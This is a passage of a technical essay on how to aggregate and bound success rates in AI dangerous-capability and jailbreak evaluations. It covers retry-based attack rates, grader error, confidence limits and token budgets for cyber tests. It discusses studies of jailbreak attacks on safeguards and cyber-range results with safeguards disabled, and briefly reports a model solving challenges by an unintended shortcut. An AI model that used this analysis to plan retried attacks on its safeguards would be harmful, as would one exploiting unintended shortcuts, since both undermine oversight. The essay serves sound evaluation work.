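The any-of-k rate fits an attacker who can easily retry and can tell when an attempt has worked. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of maths problems and found that correct answers to many of them were rare. Someone who doesn't know the solution can't find those answers by picking the most common one. Attackers who test exploits on their own copy of a program can see which ones work, but a novice with 50 explanations of why a lab procedure failed might need days at the bench to test each one. The any-of-50 rate would overstate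 how much the model helps that novice, and the single-attempt rate is more accurate.

One developer now publishes both rates for attacks on its safeguards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the share of individual attempts that produced a harmful response and the share of scenarios in which any attempt did. In biology and chemistry, attempts rarely succeeded, and fewer than half of the scenarios could be broken. Attempts also rarely succeeded in cyber, influence operations and several other areas, but a persistent automated search could break most scenarios there. The per-attempt rate alone would not have shown that difference. The per-attempt rate also depends on the search program, which deliberately explores many unproductive paths, so a more focused attacker would fail less often against the same model.

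The single-attempt rate is the right one to compare with the threshold if one failure exposes the attacker, and the all-of-k rate is right if the plan needs several successes in a row. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calls any-of-k an optimistic bound on a model's ability and all-of-k a pessimistic one. For a dangerous ability the labels swap, because a higher success rate is worse for safety. The all-of-k rate is hard to estimate from a few runs, and ten are too few to say much about eight successes in a row. *AgentWorld* (2026) takes an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and puts its all-of-8 rate at 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of those runs contains no failure. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, though, it would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time.

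Many attackers can retry but run some risk each time. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failure exposes the attacker. If both stay constant, the chance of success before exposure is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If p, the success rate of a single attempt, is 5%, an attacker who never risks exposure will eventually succeed. The chance of success falls to 84% if 1% of failures lead to exposure, to 34% if 10% do, and to the single-attempt rate of 5% if all do. Even patchy monitoring can therefore remove much of the benefit of retrying. An evaluator who knows roughly how well the likely targets are defended can choose a figure between 5% and 100%.

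For some skills the choice makes no difference. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on small tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, so every aggregation rule gives 100%. It averaged only 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retries are also least useful for evasion, because a failed attempt may have been noticed. A high any-of-k rate (the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts) on evasion would therefore be poor evidence that the model could stay hidden in a live network.

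The mean fits harms that grow with use. If a model helps write fraudulent messages, the expected harm is roughly the number of messages multiplied by the share that work and the damage each successful message does. Accidental harm can follow the same pattern. *CIPHER* (2026) tests how often AI-written cryptographic code contains a security flaw. It rejects the any-of-k rate because a flawed program stays exploitable even if the model's other attempts were clean, and instead reports the share of outputs with at least one flaw, a single-attempt rate.

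To interpret a mean, readers need to know how many queries the model receives and what mix of items the test used. A limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries, like xAI's, would allow almost 50,000 answers in a million such queries. The mix should match actual use, because a test with equal numbers of easy and hard requests gives the wrong average if nine-tenths of real requests are easy.

Most thresholds have to cover several kinds of attacker. The same record of attempts yields the success rate for each without further runs, so evaluators can base the verdict on the rate that fits the attacker named in the threshold. If no attacker is named, the any-of-k rate is the safer basis for an inability argument, because a developer cannot claim that a model is unable to do something it does once in 50 attempts.

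### Comparing scores that estimate the same thing

The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models, and published research has made mistakes in this area. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a well-known study of attacks on a language model's safeguards. The study reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival, and concluded that its own was more effective.

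The two numbers measure different things. For its own method, the study sampled 392 responses to each harmful request (8 under each of 49 settings), had a scoring model select the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if a separate judge approved that response. The rival method got one response per request. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap could exist even if the rival method were better on any single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival method 392 attempts too, for a fairer comparison.

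They then reran part of the study with 49 responses per request under each setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the model's choice of words became more random. More randomness lowered the success rate on many requests and raised it slightly on others where it had been almost zero. The model therefore became less like B and more like A.

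In a separate experiment, they sent 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with high randomness, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on the same model. The comparison is rough because the studies used different judges. But the earlier study gave its attack methods about 50 attempts and its baseline only one, so much of the apparent benefit of a sophisticated attack may have come from the extra attempts.

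Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together enough for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires the true quantities behind the scores to be comparable. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients it had. Measurement validity requires each score to measure its quantity well. They found a validity failure among the 160 requests. All were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but only one of the ten about political activities clearly would.

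Both conditions apply to capability thresholds, because a threshold is often a measurement too. OpenAI set three of its High biology thresholds at the 80th percentile of human experts. If the experts answered each question once, their scores should be compared with the model's single-attempt rate. An any-of-k rate would need a threshold from experts who also had k tries at each question.

Giving two attacks unequal numbers of attempts can reverse their ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on the same model. The first scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while the second scored 32% with one. When both had up to five, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. The experiment also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

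### Objections to the worst case

Brooker (2026) calls the any-of-k rate "exponentially forgiving" because it keeps rising with k. He illustrates this with a 20-sided die, which has a 72% chance of showing a given number at least once in 25 rolls and a 99.4% chance in 100. Model A has the same chances of succeeding at least once over as many attempts. Brooker is thinking mainly of people who use AI agents for work and who would call an agent junk if it succeeded once in ten tries. He accepts that the measure can be useful where tasks are simple, checks are reliable and no human is involved. Those conditions also describe an automated search for software flaws, so his objection is much weaker when an attacker is running such a search.

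An evaluator who is free to choose k, the number of attempts, can choose the verdict. Fixing k before the test prevents this, and the attacker's resources are the natural basis for setting it. An attacker with $5,000 and a model that costs $50 per attempt gets 100 attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, since larger ones give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck and make it harder to tell models apart. That range is sensible for comparing how well models reason, but it is too low for a safety test if the attacker can afford 500 attempts.

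Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate as a curve against the number of attempts, so that readers can find the rate for whichever number of attempts they consider relevant, up to the number the evaluator ran. Estimating the rate beyond that number requires further assumptions.

Repeated attempts also reward lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Evaluators can subtract the score expected from guessing, but with ten tries this leaves only six percentage points to distinguish a capable model from one that is guessing. It is better to ask for written answers, or to use the average for multiple choice. The average also fits the threat, since a user who gets ten different answers cannot tell which one is right.

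Grader error is the most serious objection to comparing the worst case with the threshold. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, a model with no ability will appear to solve 39.5% of items when given 50 attempts at each, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate, and 63% when given 100. The same errors would raise the model's average score by only one percentage point.

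Nguyen and colleagues also showed how much the grader can matter. They asked a small Llama 2 model to answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. A check for refusal phrases found at least one success on every request, a trained classifier found one on 80%, and a language model with detailed grading instructions found one on 50%. An informal manual review found one on about 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Still, all three automated graders had found no successes when the model answered each request once. The measured effect of repeated sampling depends on the grader, but the manual review suggests that most of the 50% was real. The model is small and old by current standards, so its rates don't apply to frontier models.

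Results are least trustworthy on items that a model passes only once in many attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that, among maths problems that first pass an automatic check only after N attempts, the expected share of false passes rises with N. The paper's human experts saw the same pattern when they regraded the answers, while AI judges underestimated the errors. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failures, a model with no ability would be credited with one success in 100 attempts on average.

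These items also have the fewest successes to check. If having a person verify every recorded success cuts the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of at least one false positive in 100 attempts falls from 63% to 1%. Google's experts reviewed Gemini 3 Pro's cyber results this way and found that it had used an unintended shortcut in 2 of its 11 solved challenges. Tests that require the model to retrieve a secret string have few false positives, though they can still pass a model that found the string in the wrong way.

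Where manual checking is impractical, evaluators can correct for known error rates. If a grader passes a share t of true successes and a share f of failures, a true success rate p produces an observed rate of tp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate − f) / (t − f).

The grader's error rates have to be measured on the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each. The grader makes different kinds of error on the two models, so their observed rates average 46% and 60%. Grader error can therefore distort averages too, although false positives alone cannot raise an average by more than f.

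An attacker who samples many answers also needs a reliable way to check them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false positives limit what resampling can achieve, whatever the computing budget. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for sampling until a check accepts an answer. The chance of ending up with a correct answer is the chance that the check accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the chance that an accepted answer is correct. If 1% of a model's answers are correct and the check accepts all of those plus 1% of the wrong ones, only about half of the accepted answers are correct. More attempts cannot raise the attacker's chance of success above that, although the any-of-k rate keeps rising towards 100%. For tasks with an unreliable check, an evaluator should give the model the same check that the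 attacker would have and grade the answer it selects.

### Between the average and the worst case

One alternative to both the average and the worst case is to choose a success rate, τ, that would matter to an attacker and report the share of tasks on which the model reaches it. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) calls this share Cover@τ. If τ is 2%, model A covers all 100 tasks and model B covers five. If τ is 10%, A covers none and B still covers five.

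The paper shows that the older rules are weighted averages of this curve:

any-of-k rate = ∫₀¹ Cover(τ) · k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ dτ.

With k = 1 the weights are equal. As k grows, they shift towards low success rates, and at k = 50 half the weight is on rates below 1.4%. An evaluator who uses k = 50 has in effect decided that a success rate of 2% is dangerous, whereas Cover@τ requires the evaluator to choose that threshold explicitly. Estimating Cover@τ takes many attempts per task, though, because 20 attempts cannot reliably distinguish a success rate of 2% from one of 5%.

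To report a high quantile, evaluators read the same curve in the other direction, fixing the share of tasks and finding the success rate. The result depends less on one exceptional task than the maximum does, but the quantile has to suit the threat. A scores 5% at both the 90th and 96th percentiles. B scores zero at the 90th but 100% at the 96th, which falls within its five perfect tasks.

Quantiles can also summarize repeated attempts at a single task with a numerical score. The best of k attempts tends to rise as k grows, while the 95th percentile approaches a fixed value. The best of 16 attempts falls, on average, at about the 94th percentile of all attempts, so Google's best-of-16 rule for AI research tasks is roughly a high quantile.

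Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success instead, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In Irregular's cyber tests, a model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. It moved through a network and exploited a known flaw in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such tasks as practically solved, because many attackers can afford these sums.

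This measure removes the need to choose k. It also makes a score of zero more meaningful, since failing to solve a task after spending $10,000 on attempts is much better evidence of inability than failing after spending $2. Unlike a success rate, it also reflects changes in the cost of running a model. If a model becomes 100 times cheaper to run, an attack that cost $100,000 now costs $1,000, although the model is no more capable. A developer with a threshold in dollars would therefore have to repeat the comparison after every price cut.

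The expected cost is still an average. In the $2,500 example, an attacker who spends exactly that amount has a 64% chance of success. Half of attackers would succeed within 35 attempts ($1,750), and one in ten would need more than 114 ($5,700). Pooling tasks also hides the differences between them again. At $50 an attempt, models A and B both cost $1,000 per success, but A's expected cost is $1,000 on every task, while B completes five tasks for $50 each and fails the other 95 however much the attacker spends. Evaluators should therefore calculate the cost separately for each task.

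Low success rates also make the estimate uncertain. Irregular does not give the number of runs behind its figures, but a single success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If the figure comes from that, the 95% confidence interval for the cost is about $190 to $38,000.

Irregular limits its proposal to attackers who can try many targets and suffer little when they fail. It contrasts them with a state-backed group attacking one well-defended system, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders or permanently close off the route. For that group, the chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than the cost. An attacker's costs can also be lower or higher than those in a test, because a skilled group may have better tools than the evaluator and an unskilled one may be unable to reproduce the evaluator's setup.

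### How reliable does the model have to be?

METR's time horizons show how strongly a result can depend on the required success rate. METR estimates how long each task in its suite takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

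On METR's older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured at the time. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If a developer had set a threshold of one hour, the model would have been far above it at 50% reliability and well below it at 80%.

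The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. METR (2026) lists as a limitation that the curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot move independently. A model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on easy ones. METR describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. The 50% figure is imprecise too, with a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 that runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

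Higher reliability is harder still to measure. According to METR, some tasks are only worth handing to an AI if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 98% would give a horizon of about 22 seconds, but the data cannot support that figure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero. A threshold that required near-certain success would therefore be very hard to test, and a failure to reach it would be weak evidence about the model.

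An attacker who can retry can make use of a model that succeeds much less than 50% of the time. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends a rule like METR's but with a lower success rate. Evaluators choose the rate in advance, such as 10%, and report the difficulty at which the model's results fall below it. METR's curve would give Opus 4.5 a 20% horizon of about 52 hours. But METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, even on its newer and larger suite, so the tests are weakest at the low success rates that would most interest a patient attacker.

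The required success rate can also affect when a model crosses a threshold. METR finds that the 50% and 80% time horizons grow at similar rates, so the choice between them has little effect on the trend. But the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 was about 11 times its 80% horizon, a gap of roughly 3.4 doublings. METR's long-run estimate is one doubling every six or seven months, though the horizons it measured grew about sixfold in the nine months before January 2026, which is closer to one doubling every three and a half months. At these rates, if the gap stayed the same, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length one to two years after reaching 50%.

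## How many samples does it take to rule a capability out?

Because a patient attacker can keep trying, a test supports the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if it rules out even low success rates. A run of failures may not be enough to do that. In Google DeepMind's test, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed about 25 times at each of 39 challenges, but it may still be able to solve some of them.

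### What zero successes leave open

Let p be the model's true chance of success on one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, evaluators set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Ten failures in a row are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 failures in a row, ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

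A shortcut called the rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n for n attempts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is slightly too high for very small tests (30% instead of the exact 26% for ten attempts) but accurate enough from about 30 attempts on.

The 95% confidence level describes how the method performs over many tests. A model whose true success rate sits exactly at the limit would record no successes in one test out of 20, and an evaluator would wrongly clear it. That error rate may be too high when the potential harm is severe. At 99% confidence, ruling out a 5% success rate takes 90 attempts with no successes, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 459.

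An attacker who can retry cares about the chance of at least one success in k attempts. After n failures, the 95% upper limit on that chance is 1 − 0.05^(k/n), which can be much higher than the limit for a single attempt.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit for one attempt | Rule of three | Upper limit for at least one success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 95% |
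| 25 | 11% | 12% | 70% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 40% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If all of an evaluator's attempts fail, and an attacker can make the same number of attempts, the result still leaves open up to a 95% chance that the attacker succeeds at least once. To lower that limit to 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker can make, all of them failures.

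Tests of long tasks rarely use close to this many runs. In a July 2026 comparison, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model ten runs at "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. A model that fails all ten runs might still have a true success rate of more than a quarter.

The more items an evaluator tests, the more likely it is that at least one limit is wrong, because each has its own 5% chance of error. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had a true success rate of 11% on each of those 39 challenges, it would still be likely to fail every attempt on about two of them. To be 95% confident about all 39 at once, an evaluator could claim only that each rate is below about 23%.

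### Attempts that are not independent

All of these figures assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. If a model chooses its words without randomness, 59 attempts at one prompt may all produce the same answer, in which case they count as a single attempt.

Faults in the test environment cause a similar problem. If there is a 10% chance that a broken tool makes every attempt fail, even a fully capable model has at least a 10% chance of recording no successes, however many attempts the evaluator runs. Evaluators can reduce this risk by first checking that a person or a prepared solution can complete the task in the same environment.

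Repeated answers within one session are not independent either. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per session and ended a session when a model gave three or more equivalent answers in a row. On three of their benchmarks, 92% to 100% of sessions without feedback ended that way. Counting each submission as a separate attempt would have made the sample look far larger than it was.

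A 2026 paper on code-writing agents reports that some evaluators mistakenly count each test case for a single program as a separate attempt at writing it. The paper has the same title, *Beyond Pass@k*, as the source of Cover@τ.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who studies why one attempt failed and adjusts the next has a rising chance of success, so a limit calculated by assuming independent attempts may be too low for that attacker.

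### Estimating the any-of-k rate

When a model succeeds on some attempts, evaluators can estimate its any-of-k rate without making exactly k attempts. The simplest method is to make k attempts at each item and count the items with at least one success, but this gives noisy results. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, used a larger sample. They made n = 200 attempts at each programming problem, counted the number of correct ones, c, and calculated

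any-of-k rate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Averaging the result over all problems gives the benchmark's score.

For example, suppose a model succeeds on 2 of 10 attempts at an item and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ instead gives 67%.

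That shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, because the curve of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises. If the observed rate is too low by chance, the estimate falls by more than it would rise if the rate were too high by the same amount. The estimator that Chen and colleagues used is unbiased but needs at least k attempts per item.

Using a benchmark's average success rate for every problem errs in the other direction, often by much more. Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which Codex succeeded 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time. The average is 36%, which would give a 99% chance of solving a problem in ten attempts. Calculated separately, the chances are almost 100%, 84% and 5%, which average 63%. The first estimate is too high because it treats all three problems as moderately difficult, when extra attempts add little on the easy problem and rarely solve the hard one.

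The shortcut also overestimates success on the full benchmark. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100 attempts, where the shortcut would predict almost 100%. In a dangerous-capability test, this error exaggerates the risk.

If no samples succeed, the estimator gives an any-of-k rate of zero for every k. This is only a best guess, so an evaluator who wants to rule a capability out still needs the upper limit.

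### Error bars for small tests

The usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of samples. If a model has no successes, the standard error is zero, so the formula implies that the true rate is exactly zero. If the observed rate is close to 100%, the interval can include rates above 100%.

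| Two-sided 95% interval | 0 of 10 succeed | 9 of 10 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0% to 0% | 71% to 109% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 60% to 98% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 31% | 55% to 99.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2% to 28% | 59% to 98% |

The exact interval reaches 31% for 0 of 10, above the 26% given earlier, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

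*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate by simulating 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions, with known success rates. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the standard error formula for large samples. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. The paper recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which remains sensible near 0% and 100%.

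A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumption about how likely each success rate was before the test. If every rate was equally likely, then after s successes in n attempts the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval covers its middle 95%. After 0 of 10, this prior still implies a one-in-12 chance that the next attempt succeeds. The prior matters most when data are scarce, so a developer who is already convinced that the model is incapable will get a reassuring interval from almost any small test. The prior should therefore be public.

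The exact interval is the better choice for ruling out a capability, although Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide for general use. Their simulation averages over all success rates from 0% to 100%, while a safety claim depends on how the interval performs near zero. The one-sided Wilson upper limit for 0 successes in 10 attempts is about 21%, but a model with a true success rate of 22% would fail all ten attempts 8% of the time, so the limit would be too low more often than the intended 5%. The exact limit is too low at most 5% of the time at every true rate, though it tends to be somewhat higher.

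Test questions about the same protocol or program need more care, because a model may get most of them right or most of them wrong. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests, even standard errors adjusted for such groups were unreliable. A Bayesian model can give each group its own success rate.

### A few long attempts or many short ones

An agent stopped after 2 million tokens may fail at a task it would have finished with 50 million, so the upper limit on its success rate applies only to attempts of the length tested.

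AISI and Irregular reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) that this had become a serious problem for cyber tests. They ran recent models on private tasks with 10 to 50 times the usual budget, with limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Each doubling of AISI's token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that it had enough runs to show the trend but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

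McFadyen and colleagues, who mostly work at AISI, analysed results from ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The models had five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the system told them whether they had succeeded. All ten were still improving at the cap. The threshold for "still improving" was low, at one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, but none of these scores can count as the model's ceiling. On The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

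Five attempts per task are enough to show such a trend across 71 tasks, but they give little information about any one task. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two of the five attempts succeed, to exclude lucky one-off successes. A task that the model solves 20% of the time would fail to meet that standard in about three out of four sets of five attempts. The rule is reasonable for comparing generations of models, but not for ruling out an ability.

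The token budget also changes how capable the best models appear. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, estimates METR-style 80% time horizons for narrow cyber tasks. For the most capable models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. As of May, the longest task in AISI's suite took a human 12 hours, so the estimate is probably an extrapolation.

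AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a human expert needs, so a small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. A small budget also misses some of the progress between models. For models released over the previous year, the trend in AISI's estimates was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

AISI's newest result comes from a harder test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.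 By the same reasoning as for zero successes, its true success rate in this setup is at least 0.05^(1/12), or 78%, at 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 22%.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168 per solution. A cap of 50 million tokens would have cut off at least half of its successful runs. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution.

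The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools or bigger budgets could improve them. But some features of the test made it easier than a real attack. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models better access than AISI had intended. The router was misconfigured in all 12 runs, so repeating the test did not correct for this.

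With a fixed total token budget, evaluators have to choose between longer attempts and more of them. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. One long attempt uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If the 5% applied equally to every task, 25 short attempts would succeed at least once 72% of the time, and short attempts would be the better choice. If the model always solved 5% of tasks within 2 million tokens and never solved the others, 25 short attempts would still solve only 5%. Of AISI's tasks, 8% needed more than 10 million tokens, which suggests that some tasks can't be solved by repeating short attempts.

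McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using one long attempt and ten short ones that each had a tenth of the tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, the short attempts solved 61% of the problems, compared with 42% for the long one. On FrontierMath, which contains very difficult maths problems, the difference was only 65% to 63%, and three of the newer models did worse with short attempts. Short attempts began to beat a long one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. Cyber tasks may be more like FrontierMath, since both reward extended work with tools.

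*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a way to decide when to start a new session instead of extending the current one. The paper compares solutions using Elo ratings, which chess uses to measure players' strength from their results. Independent repeated attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten times as many attempts wins with odds of ten to one. Across four benchmarks and budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, agents working in a single session kept improving, but their rate of gain peaked and then declined. Extending a session is the better use of tokens until its rate of gain falls below 400 points per tenfold increase, when it becomes better to start new ones.

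*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every period it examined, and that this number has grown over time. A token budget that was large enough for last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's. These findings are compatible with AISI's results if the newest models level off somewhere above 50 million tokens.

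AISI also suggests plotting the cost per success against the budget. The cost is high when the budget is too small for many successes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs already stuck. The budget at the lowest point is a sensible limit for each attempt. The method requires some successes, so it can't set the budget for a task the model has never solved.

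A frontier developer can easily afford to repeat long attempts, at least on a handful of critical tasks. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Ruling out a 5% success rate on one task with 59 such runs would therefore cost between about $600 and $3,500. The cost would probably be nearer the higher figure, because failed runs tend to use the whole token budget. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 59 attempts would cost about $9,900 and 299 would cost about $50,000.

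### Stopping when the result looks good

The exact limit is valid only if evaluators choose the number of attempts in advance. Suppose they instead recalculate it after every attempt and stop as soon as it falls below 10%. They would stop after 29 attempts with no successes, 46 with one, 61 with two or 76 with three. A model with a true rate of 10% would pass any one of these tests no more than 5% of the time if evaluators had chosen that test beforehand. Trying them in turn gives the model several chances to pass, and it does so about 10% of the time by attempt 76. That figure rises with further attempts.

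An evaluator can cause this problem unintentionally by ordering another batch of runs because the first result was borderline. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually get a "significant" result, even when there is no real effect.

Sequential methods let an evaluator check results repeatedly, and they can be understood as a series of bets. An evaluator who wants to rule out a success rate of 5% starts with $1 of imaginary money and bets that the true rate is lower, say 1%. Each failed attempt multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, a gain of about 4%, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, which leaves a fifth. If the true rate is 5% or more, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The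 evaluator can therefore check after every attempt, and stop and rule out the 5% rate once the money reaches $20.

This flexibility requires some extra attempts. With no successes, the money reaches $20 after 73 attempts, compared with 59 for a test of fixed size. Each success raises the number of failures needed by about 39. In return, a single success doesn't end the test, and the evaluator can continue for as long as the budget allows. Statisticians call such a running total an e-process, and it has to reach 1/α for an error rate of α.

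Zhou and colleagues extend the method to auditors who also choose where to look next based on what they have found so far. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a chosen share of the total and on which a system's average score is below a threshold. In a capability test, the counterpart would be a group of tasks on which the model is dangerously good.

An auditor who bets against the system can report a failure mode as soon as the auditor's money reaches the required level, but passing the system takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the auditor has made a preset number of observations, no valid procedure is more likely to pass a sound system than a flawed one. An auditor who is still learning might find the weakness on the next try, so an early pass would be a guess about what the rest of the search would find.

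One test of the method used science questions and a simulated weakness in chemistry. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could confirm it with 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often missed it and passed the system. In a second experiment, an AI system extracted 28 kinds of information from clinical notes, with 58% to 100% accuracy depending on the category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker categories without being told which they were. The false-alarm rate holds even if the auditor is poor, but a pass shows that a system is sound only if the auditor would have found a weakness that was there.

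### What more attempts cannot fix

If a model fails 1,000 times in a row in one setup, the upper limit on its success rate in that setup is about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The same model might still succeed half the time with a better prompt, better tools or a larger budget.

On Zero Energy, a token cap could have produced an upper limit far below the model's actual success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, or roughly 22 million tokens at the median run's price per token. With a cap of 10 million tokens, AISI would probably have recorded 12 failures in 12 attempts. The exact formula would then have given an upper limit of 22% on the success rate, although the model succeeds at least 78% of the time when it has enough tokens. If 299 capped attempts had all failed, the limit would have been even less accurate, at 1%.

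Feedback can matter as much as budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they didn't. An attacker who tests exploits on a copy of the target gets this kind of feedback, so a cyber test without it would understate the risk. McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple agent software throughout and describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

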